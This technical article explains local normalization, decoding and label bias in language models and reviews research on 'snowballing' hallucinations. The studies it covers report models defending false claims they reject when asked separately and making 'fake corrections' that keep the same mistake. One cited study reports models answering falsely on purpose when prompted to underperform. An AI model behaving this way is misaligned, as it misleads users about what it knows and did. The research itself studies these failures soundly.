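# Local Normalization in Language Models and Commitment to False Claims

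## How a language model chooses words and what it means to endorse a claim

A language model such as GPT-4 or Claude writes from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. This conversion is called local normalization because it covers only the next token. A selection rule then picks a token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats. Models that work this way are called autoregressive, and nearly all large language models in use are of this type.

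Once the rule has picked a token, the token stays, and later tokens must continue from it. A model that opens with a wrong answer may therefore go on to support it with false claims, including claims it would otherwise reject. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4, when asked whether 9677 is prime, answered no and offered 13 × 745 as a factorization. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a separate session, GPT-4 denied that 13 is a factor of 9677. Local normalization could explain this behaviour, but so could other features of the procedure, and distinguishing between them requires exact definitions.

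### From scores to probabilities

The prefix is everything the model has in front of it when it picks the next token: the prompt and its own text so far. Write $s(v \mid \text{prefix})$ for the score of token $v$ after that prefix. Scores (engineers call them logits) can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

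$$p(v \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{e^{s(v \mid \text{prefix})}}{\sum_{u} e^{s(u \mid \text{prefix})}}$$

The sum in the softmax runs over the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens the model can write. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 3, 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. Adding the same amount to all three scores would not change these probabilities, because it cancels in the division, so only the differences between scores at one position matter.

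The probability of a whole text $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ after a prompt $x$ is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken after the prefix that precedes it:

$$p_{\text{local}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The last token of every text is a special end marker, which lets one probability distribution cover texts of different lengths. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) require this marker by a maximum length, which guarantees that the probabilities of all possible texts sum to one.

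Global normalization does the division once. The model gives the complete text a single total score $S(x, y)$, and the denominator is one sum over every text it could have written:

$$p_{\text{global}}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{S(x, y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{S(x, y')}}$$

Such a model is also called an energy-based model. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) uses the two terms interchangeably and defines the energy as the negative of the score, so probable texts have low energy.

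The two forms are easiest to compare when they share their scores. Andor, Alberti and colleagues (2016), in *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks*, a Google paper on software that labels and parses sentences, let the total score be the sum of the step scores. The numerators are then identical:

$$p_{\text{local}}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\sum_t s_t}}{\prod_t Z_t}, \qquad p_{\text{global}}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\sum_t s_t}}{Z}$$

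Here $s_t$ is the score of the token at step $t$, $Z_t$ is the softmax denominator at that step, and $Z$ is the single global sum. $Z$ is the same for every text that answers a given prompt, while $Z_t$ depends on the prefix and so differs from text to text. Suppose a model writes a bad opening, and every token that could follow it gets a score ten points lower than it otherwise would. Each text with that opening becomes far less probable in the global model, but in the local model the ten points cancel and the opening keeps its probability. This cancellation causes label bias, the weak ability of a locally normalized model to lower the probability of an earlier choice when later evidence counts against it.

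Developers nevertheless normalize locally because it takes far less computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and texts of 20 tokens, the local model needs 20 sums of 100,000 terms each, or two million terms in all. The global sum has $100{,}000^{20}$ terms, which is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares this to paying a debt in small instalments or in a single payment that nobody can afford. Drawing a text from a global model is also hard. It usually takes Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that repeatedly revise a draft at random, and Blondel and colleagues note that in practice nobody runs these long enough to get exact samples. They also point out that the chain rule of probability can break any distribution over whole texts into next-token probabilities. A product of next-token probabilities can therefore represent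 any distribution in principle, although a particular network may be unable to compute the probabilities it would need.

### Picking the token

Decoding turns the probabilities from the softmax into text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Plain sampling, called ancestral sampling in the literature, draws each token at random according to the unmodified probabilities.

Most other methods alter each next-token distribution before drawing from it. Temperature divides all the scores by a number $\tau$ before the softmax. With the toy scores 3, 2 and 0, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading token from 70.5% to 88%, and 2 lowers it to 55%. At $\tau = 1$ the result is plain sampling, and as $\tau$ approaches zero it becomes greedy choice. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. Nucleus sampling, or top-p,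 keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. In the toy example, a threshold of 0.9 keeps two tokens and 0.7 keeps one.

Nadeem, He and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* that top-k, nucleus and low-temperature sampling all preserve the ranking of the tokens. If "No" is the most likely first word of an answer, it remains the most likely under all three. They also generated news text with a small GPT-2 model and found the methods about equally good once tuned to the same diversity. They measured the text's fluency and variety, but not whether it was true.

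Beam search carries several prefixes at once, extends each by every possible token, and keeps the best few results for the next round. It can therefore drop an opening that looked best at first, provided a rival is still in the beam when that opening falls behind. Andor and colleagues explain that beam search ranks prefixes by their accumulated log-probabilities in a local model and by their accumulated raw scores in a global model.

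People outside the company that runs a model cannot always choose among these methods. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI's widely used interface did not offer beam search. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), setting temperature, top-p or top-k in a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. Researchers therefore tend to need models they can run themselves to compare decoding methods cleanly.

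In standard pretraining, the model predicts each token of a document from the document's true preceding text, as *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) describes, and its own predictions never enter the prefix. This method, called teacher forcing, is efficient because the computer can process all positions of a document in parallel. However, it creates a mismatch with later use, when the prefix contains the model's own mistakes. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that models trained this way never learn to handle errors that compound during generation. That claim applies only to teacher forcing on its own, since many developers later add reinforcement learning, which trains the model on text it has generated.

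### Three meanings of "endorse"

Nobody can open a language model and look up what it holds to be true, so a statement that the model "endorses" a claim has to be a statement about its outputs. It can mean three things, and they can come apart in one and the same model:

- The most probable text asserts the claim. Of all complete answers to the prompt, the one with the highest probability contains it.
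- The claim has a high total probability. This is the summed probability of all complete texts that assert it.
- The separate verdict is favourable. When someone asks about the claim alone, in a fresh session, the model accepts it.

The most probable text is the weakest of the three candidates for what a model "really" holds, although it sounds like the natural one. Welleck and colleagues repeat a standard illustration. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.51, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which nobody will ever see. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) gives an example closer to language, a distribution over good 100-word stories in which each word has an independent one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. The most probable stories have no mistakes, since each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not. Yet a sampled story has ten mistakes on average, and only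 about one in 38,000 has none.

In real translation systems, the most probable output can also be rare. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) drew 1,000 plain samples for each input sentence and checked whether they included the beam-search translation, which approximates the most probable one. On held-out data they did for 54% to 92% of sentences, depending on the system, but in the test domain of the low-resource setting they did for only 5% to 8%. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) notes that the most probable translation under such a model is often the empty string. A translation's probability is a product of many numbers below one, so it shrinks with length. The empty string can therefore be more probable than any particular good translation and still be rare, and it would be odd to conclude that the model endorses it.

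Total probability avoids this problem because it adds up all the wordings of a claim. It needs a convention for counting texts that assert the claim and later withdraw it, and nobody can compute it exactly for a real model because there are far too many texts to sum over. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) treats finding the probability that a continuation has some property as an estimation problem. The simplest method is to sample many answers and count how many assert the claim. With 100 samples and a true value of 0.4, the standard error is about five percentage points.

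Counting works because of an identity that matters for everything that follows. Let $A$ be the set of complete texts that assert the claim. Plain sampling produces a text $y$ by drawing $y_1$ with probability $p(y_1 \mid x)$, then $y_2$ with probability $p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)$, and so on to the end marker. The chance of getting exactly $y$ is the product of these numbers, which is how $p_{\text{local}}(y \mid x)$ was defined. The chance of getting some text that asserts the claim is therefore

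$$\Pr(\text{sample asserts the claim}) = \sum_{y \in A} p_{\text{local}}(y \mid x)$$

and the right-hand side is the claim's total probability. Welleck and colleagues state the general fact: sampling token by token is mathematically equivalent to drawing a whole text at once from the model's distribution. A plainly sampled model thus states a falsehood exactly as often as its distribution over whole texts says it should. Any single answer may go wrong at the first word and never recover, but such answers are already in the sum at their proper weight. If "endorse" means total probability, local normalization alone opens no gap between what a model endorses and what it writes.

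The identity holds for plain sampling but generally fails for greedy choice, temperatures other than one and truncation, because these change the distribution. It also takes the trained model as given, so it does not rule out that local normalization affects which probabilities a model learns.

When people say that a model "knew better", they usually mean the separate verdict, which the model gives in response to a different prompt. The formulas don't guarantee that the two answers agree, because the probability of writing "13 × 745" after a prefix that ends in "No" and the probability of writing "No" when asked whether 13 divides 9677 are computed from different inputs. Global normalization doesn't change this, since the denominator sums over all answers to one prompt and a second prompt has its own denominator. Any agreement has to come from training. The verdict is also model output, so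 it can be wrong or change with the phrasing of the question.

### The number 9677, with invented probabilities

A toy version of the prime-number question, with invented probabilities, illustrates the differences. The prompt asks whether 9677 is prime. The model begins "Yes" with probability 0.4, and only one completion can follow. It begins "No" with probability 0.6, and then gives one of six equally likely false factorizations.

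| Complete text | First word | Rest of the text | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", with its one completion | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| "No", with a false factorization (each of six) | 0.6 | 1/6 | 0.1 |

Under greedy choice, the model writes "No" because 0.6 is greater than 0.4, and it must then continue with one of the false factorizations. The most probable whole text begins with "Yes" and has probability 0.4, compared with 0.1 for each of the six false factorizations. Plain sampling produces "Yes" in 40% of runs and "No" in 60%, matching their total probabilities. The model therefore favors the false answer by total probability, even though its most probable text gives the true one. The table doesn't show the separate verdict, which is how the model would answer if someone asked about one of the six factorizations alone.

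Beam search with two prefixes finds the "Yes" text. It keeps both openings after the first word, and when "No" branches into different factorizations, each "No" text has probability 0.1, while the "Yes" text stays at 0.4. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.5 removes "Yes" at the first step. Sharpening separates the two views further, because a low temperature sharpens the distribution over each next word and favours "No", while sharpening the distribution over whole texts favours "Yes".

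In the example, the true answer is the most probable text because it has one wording and the false answer has six. If the truth had six equally good explanations and the falsehood had one stock phrase, the most probable text would be false. This case is realistic because a popular misconception often has a fixed wording. The example is therefore not evidence that whole texts are more truthful than single words.

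Local normalization is not why greedy choice goes wrong here. If we give each of the seven texts a total score equal to the logarithm of its probability in the table and normalize once over all seven, the resulting global model has exactly the same distribution. Generating from it greedily, word by word, would again produce "No".

### Four candidate causes

When a real model answers "No" and then defends the answer with a false factorization, at least four things could be responsible.

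Local normalization is one possible reason a model commits to a false claim. If false factorizations all score badly, their low scores cannot lower the probability of the "No" that led to them, because the softmax after "No" distributes a total probability of 1 among the continuations, however poor they all are. To isolate this effect, an experimenter would compare models that differ only in their denominators.

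Another is how tokens are picked. In the toy example, greedy decoding turns a 60% probability of "No" into "No" every time. This is the easiest of the four to test on a model whose weights are available, because researchers can change the decoding method while keeping the model fixed.

A model may also do too little computation to get a token right. It normally produces each token in a single pass through its network, however hard the token is to get right. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) tries to relax this limit. If the answer begins with "Yes" or "No", the model has one pass after reading the question to determine whether 9677 is prime. Zhang and colleagues argue that for large enough numbers, a single pass is very probably not enough. The first word is then close to a guess, and normalizing the probabilities differently would not supply the missing arithmetic.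 Reasoning before answering might. Many current models do this by default, and Anthropic says users cannot turn it off on Claude Opus 5.5.

The remaining explanation is consistency with the prefix. In training documents, a passage that opens by denying something usually goes on to argue for the denial. A model that has learned this pattern well will give high probability to a supporting argument after "No", whether or not a sound one exists. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation for the false factorizations. A globally normalized model trained on the same documents would presumably learn the same pattern, since few whole texts reverse themselves halfway. Researchers can test the explanation directly by writing the wrong opening into the model's answer and checking whether the model goes on to support it or correct it.

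## False claims that a model rejects when asked separately

The false factorization of 9677 comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues asked 1,500 questions designed to make such errors frequent. They expected errors when a question invites a yes or no before any explanation and the answer takes more steps to work out than a model can carry out while producing one token. They call it snowballing when a model makes further false claims to support an earlier one, but rejects those further claims when asked about them separately. The definition requires this rejection because a model that simply has its facts wrong will also explain its wrong answers with falsehoods.

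### Three sets of 500 questions

One set has 500 questions about whether a number is prime. The numbers are randomly chosen primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer is always yes. Another set is about whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college. Zhang and colleagues paired the states with twelve colleges and removed by hand every pair that matched a real senator, so the right answer is always no. In the flight questions, the prompt lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, and the model must say whether a series of flights leads from one named city to another. The two cities are always in unconnected parts of the network, so the right answer is always no.

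Fixing the right answer makes the errors easy to inspect. A model that calls a prime number composite will usually offer factors, and one that wrongly says yes to the other questions will usually name a senator or describe a route, and anyone can check these claims.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 (the model then behind ChatGPT) and GPT-4 in April and May 2023, using greedy decoding. The version of the paper for ICML 2024, a machine learning conference, added LLaMA2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 began its answers with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 98.40% of the time. They reported average accuracy of 39.87% for GPT-3.5 and 16.6% for GPT-4, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

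For each wrong answer, they then extracted the false supporting claim. They did this by hand for the flight routes and used GPT-3.5 for the factors and senators' names, finding no errors in the 30 GPT-3.5 extractions they checked for each set. They opened a new session with the model that had made the claim and asked about the claim alone. For example, GPT-4 had claimed that the prime 9791 equals 13 × 751, but in the new session it answered that 9791 is not divisible by either 13 or 751.

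| Model | Measure | Flights | Primes | Senators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Wrong answers | 82.0% | 67.8% | 30.6% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | False claims rejected separately | 96.6% | 36.9% | 68.6% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4 | Wrong answers | 88.4% | 74.8% | 87.0% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4 | False claims rejected separately | 94.3% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 87.0% |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | Wrong answers | 97.4% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 66.7% |
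| LLaMA2-70B-chat | False claims rejected separately | 97.3% | 86.7% | 97.0% | 93.7% |

The rates behind these averages vary widely. GPT-3.5 rejected only 37% of its false factorizations, so most of its errors on primes were not snowballing, because Zhang and colleagues did not count a claim as snowballing if the model stood by it. GPT-4 also stood by some false claims. It said that Willis Smith, a North Carolina senator, had attended Dartmouth College, which is false, and in the new session it confirmed the degree and supplied a graduation year. Such cases were a minority for GPT-4. In 1,086 of its 1,500 answers, it was wrong and supported its answer with a claim it later rejected.

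In one of the senator examples, GPT-4 was asked whether any New Hampshire senator had attended the University of Pennsylvania. It said yes and named John P. Hale. It then wrote that Hale graduated from Bowdoin College, as it also did in the new session, but added that he later attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School. The answer already included the correct college, and the false claim about law school looks like an addition to support the opening "Yes."

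### Reasoning first, higher temperatures and beam search

When Zhang and colleagues added the instruction "Let's think step by step" to make the models reason before answering, GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9% and GPT-3.5's from 60.1% to 9.4%. LLaMA2-70B-chat's stayed at about 67%. GPT-4 made only 58 errors with the instruction, but in 55 of them it still supported the error with a claim that it rejected when asked separately.

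The improvement was also fragile. Zhang and colleagues combined three questions into one, for instance by asking whether any of three numbers was not prime. Given the same instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 got 56.9% of the combined questions wrong and GPT-3.5 got 60.2% wrong. They read the outputs and found that the models had again committed to answers too early.

Temperature made almost no difference to GPT-4's error rate, which was 83.4% with greedy decoding, 82.5% at a temperature of 0.6 and 81.7% at 0.9. At a temperature of 1, a model gives wrong answers as often as their total probability implies, and 0.9 is close to 1. So GPT-4's distribution itself favoured the wrong answers, and greedy decoding does not explain the high error rate.

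Beam search can drop a wrong opening, but Zhang and colleagues could not test it on OpenAI's models for the first preprint. For the ICML version, they ran LLaMA2-70B-chat with ten beams. Errors on primes fell from 49.6% to 35.2%, errors on senators rose from 53.0% to 73.0%, and the average over all three sets stayed at 66.7%. They concluded that beam search does not change the aggregate result.

I would put little weight on that average, if only because of the flight questions.

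The figures for them under beam search are identical to those for a temperature of 0.6, and the paper gives the number of errors as 459 in one place and 495 in another, which suggests a copying mistake. On primes and senators alone, beam search produced 541 errors in 1,000 answers, against 513 for greedy decoding. Beam search made the model say "Yes" more often on both sets, which reduced errors on primes, where the right answer is always "Yes", and increased them on senators, where it is always "No". The model may have become more inclined to answer "Yes" without becoming more accurate.

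### One right answer per set

The same doubt applies to the whole design, because a model that answers "No" to every question about primes gets all 500 wrong without doing any arithmetic.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. It at first tested them only on primes, and GPT-4 appeared to have become drastically worse. The blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticized this all-prime test set. It added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The all-prime test had made a change in the model's usual guess look like a collapse in ability.

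A later version of the paper by Chen, Zaharia and Zou tests GPT-4 on 500 composites and 500 primes, with the primes taken from Zhang and colleagues. The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of these numbers composite and scored 51.1%. The March version scored 59.6% without step-by-step reasoning and 84.0% when told to reason step by step. The second score is much better than the blog post implies, and the choice of composites probably explains part of the gap. The blog post used only products of two primes, each above 30, while Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew composites at random, and many of those are even or end in 5.

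The criticism also applies to Zhang and colleagues' error rates. When they reran their test in March 2024, GPT-4 called 98.8% of the primes composite, which is close to a fixed answer. Any habit of giving a fixed answer would have to depend on the type of question, though, because in 2023 GPT-4 said "No" to most of the primes and "Yes" to most of the senator and flight questions. Either way, the 16.6% accuracy does not estimate how GPT-4 would have done on a fair mix of questions.

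This objection does not undermine the finding about supporting claims. If GPT-4 answers "No" by default and then gives a false factorization that it would reject when asked separately, it is still snowballing. But a wrong first answer does not always lead to false supporting claims. Chen, Zaharia and Zou report that the March version of GPT-3.5, when prompted to reason step by step, tended to write "No" before reasoning. In their example, it then reasoned correctly and concluded that 17077 is prime, contradicting its first answer.

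### What a fresh question changes

The separate verdict has a similar weakness, because the right response to a false claim is always "No", whether the question is about a factor, a flight or a senator's college. Zhang and colleagues did not include a comparison set of true claims, such as real factors of composite numbers, so a model that habitually said "No" to divisibility questions would appear to know the answers. GPT-3.5 did not have this habit, since it accepted most of its false factorizations. GPT-4 rejected 92.5% of its own, but it is unclear how much of that figure reflects arithmetic rather than such a habit.

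The fresh question is also easier. A model has to try all 25 primes up to 97 to establish by trial division that 9791 is prime, but only one to answer whether 9791 is divisible by 13. Similarly, finding a route requires combining several flights, while checking a single flight only requires looking for it in a list. A model with no tendency to defend its earlier words could therefore propose a wrong factor and reject it a moment later.

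*HACK* (2025) also reports that changes to the surrounding prompt, such as adding a persona or implying permission to perform less well, were enough to produce false answers to questions that a model has the knowledge to answer correctly. Two prompts can therefore produce conflicting answers even if neither contains an earlier mistake by the model.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) measures belief more directly with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from a model's internal state whether an answer is correct. Models rarely retracted wrong answers, even ones they recognized as wrong in a separate interaction, and did so only when the probe indicated disbelief at the time of writing. The probe's reading often differed from the knowledge the models showed on separate factual questions. Directly altering the internal state also changed retraction behavior. These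 findings support the basic observation of Zhang and colleagues, but a model's rejection of a claim in a new session does not establish that it knew the claim was false while writing it.

Of the four candidate causes, the experiment cannot test local normalization, because all three models normalize locally. The temperature results largely rule out greedy choice. Limited computation and consistency with the prefix remain, and step-by-step prompting does not separate them, since it gives the model more computation and also postpones the commitment. A sharper test would use the same checking question with and without the wrong opening in the prefix, and would include true claims.

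Zhang and colleagues give a reasonable argument from training data for why a model stays consistent with what it has already written. People correct their drafts before publishing them, so the data contains few documents in which the writer makes a mistake and then retracts it. Retractions after "No" were improbable, but nothing in the softmax prevents them, and GPT-4 did produce some.

### Newer models

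Nobody appears to have repeated the full two-stage test on models from 2025 or 2026, and the old error rates are certainly out of date. In 2023, GPT-4 answered only 11.6% of the flight questions correctly. On the hardest of three levels of a graph connectivity test in *GraphOmni* (2025), Claude 3.5 scored 97.0%, o4-mini 92.0% and GPT-4o 90.6%, while random guessing scored 66.4%. The tasks and prompts differ, so the figures don't measure progress, but they make it unlikely that current models would fail the flight questions at close to the old rate. Many current models also reason before they answer, which removes the condition that Zhang and colleagues relied on.

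A separate question is whether one false claim still leads to another. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had open models write long factual answers with their reasoning mode switched off, then used Claude with web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall, but those claims were more clustered.

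Neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail, so clustering alone does not show that the earlier error caused the later one. Chakrabarti found that the ratio stayed above 1 in answers that contained both kinds of claim, which controls for the difficulty of the topic as a whole but not for difficult passages within it. Chakrabarti also intervened after the first unsupported claim, using a stronger model to reduce the probability of tokens on which the two models disagreed unusually, while keeping their average disagreement fixed. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. However, the stronger model's knowledge influenced which tokens lost probability, so the test does not isolate the effect of the prefix. Chakrabarti did not ask the models for separate verdicts, so it is unknown how many of these claims were snowballing in the strict sense.

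Recent models are also unreliable judges of false claims in general. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested five models as checkers in a chain of AI agents, using 346 false numerical values. Detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. The false values were plausible in size, and the checkers had no access to the true ones. A model that accepts a claim when asked separately may therefore do so only because the claim sounds right.

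### Wrong turns in long reasoning

A model that reasons before answering can still commit itself too early during that reasoning. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, examined 484 wrong answers to mathematics problems and classed 89% of them as traps. They define a trap as an early wrong assumption, unjustified leap or improper simplification that restricts the later reasoning and that the model does not undo even when it checks its work.

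| Model | Wrong answers | Classed as traps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 169 | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-8B | 121 | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 108 | 87.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86 | 80.2% |

The 89% figure is open to some doubt. Another language model, GLM-4.7, assigned the labels. It saw the correct answer and was instructed to identify exactly one trap, or to return an empty response if it found none. Almost any failed solution has an earliest serious mistake, so a judge with these instructions will find traps in most of them. Two people checked 100 of the labels and agreed with the judge 93% of the time, but they were reviewing its suggestions rather than labelling from scratch. While preparing training data, Chen, Yu and colleagues also discarded 406 solutions that reached the correct answer even though the judge had found a trap that the model never escaped. Either those labels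 were wrong or the traps did not have the effect that the definition requires.

Their restart experiment is better evidence, because it changes the prefix. They cut the reasoning off at one of several points, let the model continue afresh and counted how often it reached the right answer. For GPT-OSS-20B, cutting at the trap led to the right answer in 17.5% of attempts, compared with 6.7% for cutting later, where the model was trying to check or revise its work, and 4.3% for cutting at random positions. The order was the same for the two smaller models. So leaving the wrong step in the prefix makes the model less likely to recover. But the problems were hard for these models, and more than four in five attempts failed even with the step removed, so the prefix alone cannot explain most of these failures.

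A method based on this result trains a small model to predict where the trap is and how likely the solver is to escape it. If escape looks likely, the solver continues. Otherwise it restarts from before the predicted trap, in severe cases with a higher temperature or an added instruction to rethink the problem. Compared with the average of four independent attempts, accuracy over five benchmarks rose by 1.7 points for the 4B model, 4.6 for the 8B model and 1.5 for the 20B model, but fell by 1.4 points for the 120B model. The small model found the exact segment only 29% of the time, and restarting in the wrong place can discard good work.

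*FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors"; Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models produce several solutions within one piece of reasoning, later solutions seldom correct a wrong first one. The paper's figures exclude cases in which both solutions were right but include cases in which a wrong solution replaced a right one. Of the cases that began with a wrong solution, 92% to 99% stayed wrong, depending on the model and test. This persistence does not necessarily show commitment to the first solution, since a model that cannot solve a problem will also fail at a second independent attempt.

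To trace how errors spread, Jiang and colleagues used a method based on OpenAI's o1 to find the errors in each solution. Another language model then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely each earlier error was to have caused a later one. Each error was linked to the nearest earlier error that scored 4 or more, if any, and the linked errors formed trees. Four experts scored 500 pairs of errors, and the model agreed with them on whether to draw a link 94% of the time. This agreement doesn't show whether the errors themselves were correctly identified. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, first solutions by Qwen3-8B had an average of 6.9 trees with 7.1 errors each, or roughly 49 errors per solution, although the model answered 61% of the problems correctly. Many of those errors must have been harmless or mislabelled, unless the averages cover only failed solutions.

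Jiang and colleagues also intervened by copying the model's state once a small tree had formed and letting it continue twice, once with the original error corrected and once without. The corrected runs ended with 42% as many errors per tree as the uncorrected runs. Correcting only a later error worked poorly, because in 84% of cases the earlier error, left uncorrected, soon led to another. These comparisons hold the model and the problem fixed, so they support a causal role for the prefix, although the error counts depend on the same fallible labels.

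In a further test, Jiang and colleagues inserted a message telling Qwen3-8B that its early reasoning contained an error. During the first solution, the model made a real correction 67% of the time. During later solutions, 64% of its responses were what they call fake corrections, in which the model edits the wording but keeps reasoning from the same mistake. In another 31%, it did not correct the error at all.

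## Label bias in taggers and parsers

The experiments on snowballing and on wrong turns in reasoning cannot show what local normalization contributes. Researchers in speech recognition and grammatical analysis studied that question long before chatbots existed. They worked with taggers, which give each word of a sentence a label such as "noun", and parsers, which identify the word that each word depends on. These models were small enough that researchers could train local and global versions and compare them.

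### States with few exits

In *Une Approche théorique de l'Apprentissage Connexionniste*, a doctoral thesis on speech recognition, Bottou (1991) described label bias as a frequent limit on probabilistic systems built from modules. By Bottou's account, a solution took three more years. Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira (2001) named the problem in *Conditional Random Fields*. The term now has a second meaning. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) use it for a model's tendency to favour some answer options for reasons unrelated to the question, such as their length.

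Lafferty and colleagues criticized a type of tagger called a maximum-entropy Markov model. It moves from state to state as it reads its input, and each state stands for a label. At every step, it uses its current state and the current input symbol to assign a probability to each possible next state. These probabilities sum to one, so each state passes all the probability it receives to its successors. Bottou called this the conservation of score mass. The input symbol can change how the probability is divided among the successors but not the total, so if a state has only one successor, the symbol has no effect.

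"Conditional Random Fields: Probabilistic Models for Segmenting and Labeling Sequence Data" illustrates label bias with a model that has to tell "rib" from "rob". The letter r fits both words, so each path gets about half the probability. The next letter is i, which in training appeared often at this point on the "rib" path and almost never on the "rob" path. But each path has only one possible next state, which receives all of that path's probability whatever the letter, so the split stays the same. If "rob" was slightly more common in the training data, the model will choose "rob" whether the vowel is i or o.

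The older hidden Markov model also normalizes locally, but it avoids label bias because it assigns probabilities to the letters as well as to the states, so an unexpected letter makes a path less probable. Suppose each state produces its own letter 29 times in 32 and each of the three other letters once in 32. The letter i then multiplies the probability of the "rib" path by 29/32 and that of the "rob" path by 1/32, leaving "rib" with about 97% of the probability.

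Lafferty and colleagues generated data with this level of noise, using 2,000 samples for training and 500 for testing. The maximum-entropy Markov model had an error rate of 42%, not far from guessing. Their conditional random field, which uses the same states but normalizes once over all label sequences for the input, had an error rate of 4.6%.

Bottou had discussed two other remedies. One is to merge the two paths until the vowel, so that the model chooses between them only once it has the evidence. Lafferty and colleagues objected that this is not always possible and can require an enormous number of states. The other is to connect every state to every other and let training find a good structure, but this makes no use of what the designer already knows about the task.

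On real text, the difference was much smaller. When Lafferty and colleagues tagged English newspaper text, the maximum-entropy Markov model mislabelled 6.37% of words, the hidden Markov model 5.69% and the conditional random field 5.55%. Adding spelling clues, such as capital letters and the ending "-ing", lowered the maximum-entropy model's error rate to 4.81% and the conditional random field's to 4.27%. The clues thus helped the maximum-entropy model about twice as much as changing its normalization would have.

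The local taggers also had faults other than label bias. In *Conditional Structure versus Conditional Estimation in NLP Models*, Klein and Manning (2002) traced some tagging errors to other mismatches between the model's independence assumptions and real language. Their maximum-entropy Markov model tagged 89.22% of words correctly. When they hid the words with only one possible tag, its accuracy rose to 90.44%. If the model's only fault were ignoring its observations, hiding some of them should not have improved its accuracy.

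### A proof with two short inputs

Andor and colleagues use a small example to prove that a locally normalized model that reads its input from left to right cannot represent some distributions. The only inputs in the data are "a b c", whose correct tags are A B C, and "a b e", whose correct tags are A D E. Whether b should be tagged B or D depends on the next symbol.

Suppose the local model chooses each tag after seeing the input up to that point and all its earlier tags. The probabilities of the two correct answers are then

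$$p(\text{A B C} \mid \text{a b c}) = p(\text{A} \mid \text{a}) \cdot p(\text{B} \mid \text{A}, \text{a b}) \cdot p(\text{C} \mid \text{A B}, \text{a b c})$$

$$p(\text{A D E} \mid \text{a b e}) = p(\text{A} \mid \text{a}) \cdot p(\text{D} \mid \text{A}, \text{a b}) \cdot p(\text{E} \mid \text{A D}, \text{a b e})$$

No factor can exceed 1, so neither product can exceed its middle factor. The two middle factors belong to the same distribution, because the model has seen only "a b" in both cases. B and D therefore share a total probability of at most 1, and

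$$p(\text{A B C} \mid \text{a b c}) + p(\text{A D E} \mid \text{a b e}) \le 1$$

The model can give each correct answer a probability of one half, or it can always get one input right and the other wrong. More training data or a larger network would not help, because the proof holds for any scoring function.

The global model in the proof has one parameter, $\alpha$. A tag sequence scores $\alpha$ for each symbol-tag pair and each pair of neighbouring tags that occurs in the data. For the input "a b c", the sequence A B C scores $5\alpha$. The sequence A D E scores $4\alpha$, because c never has the tag E, and A D C also scores $4\alpha$, because C never follows D. The other 122 possible sequences score at most $3\alpha$. With $\alpha = 10$, the correct sequence has a probability of about 99.99%. The correct sequence for "a b e" has the same probability by the same calculation, so the two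 probabilities add up to nearly 2.

Each score in the global model also depends only on the symbols read so far. But when c arrives after the tag D, both continuations, C and E, get low scores, which lowers the total score of any sequence that includes D. In the local model, the softmax after D turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so D is not penalized.

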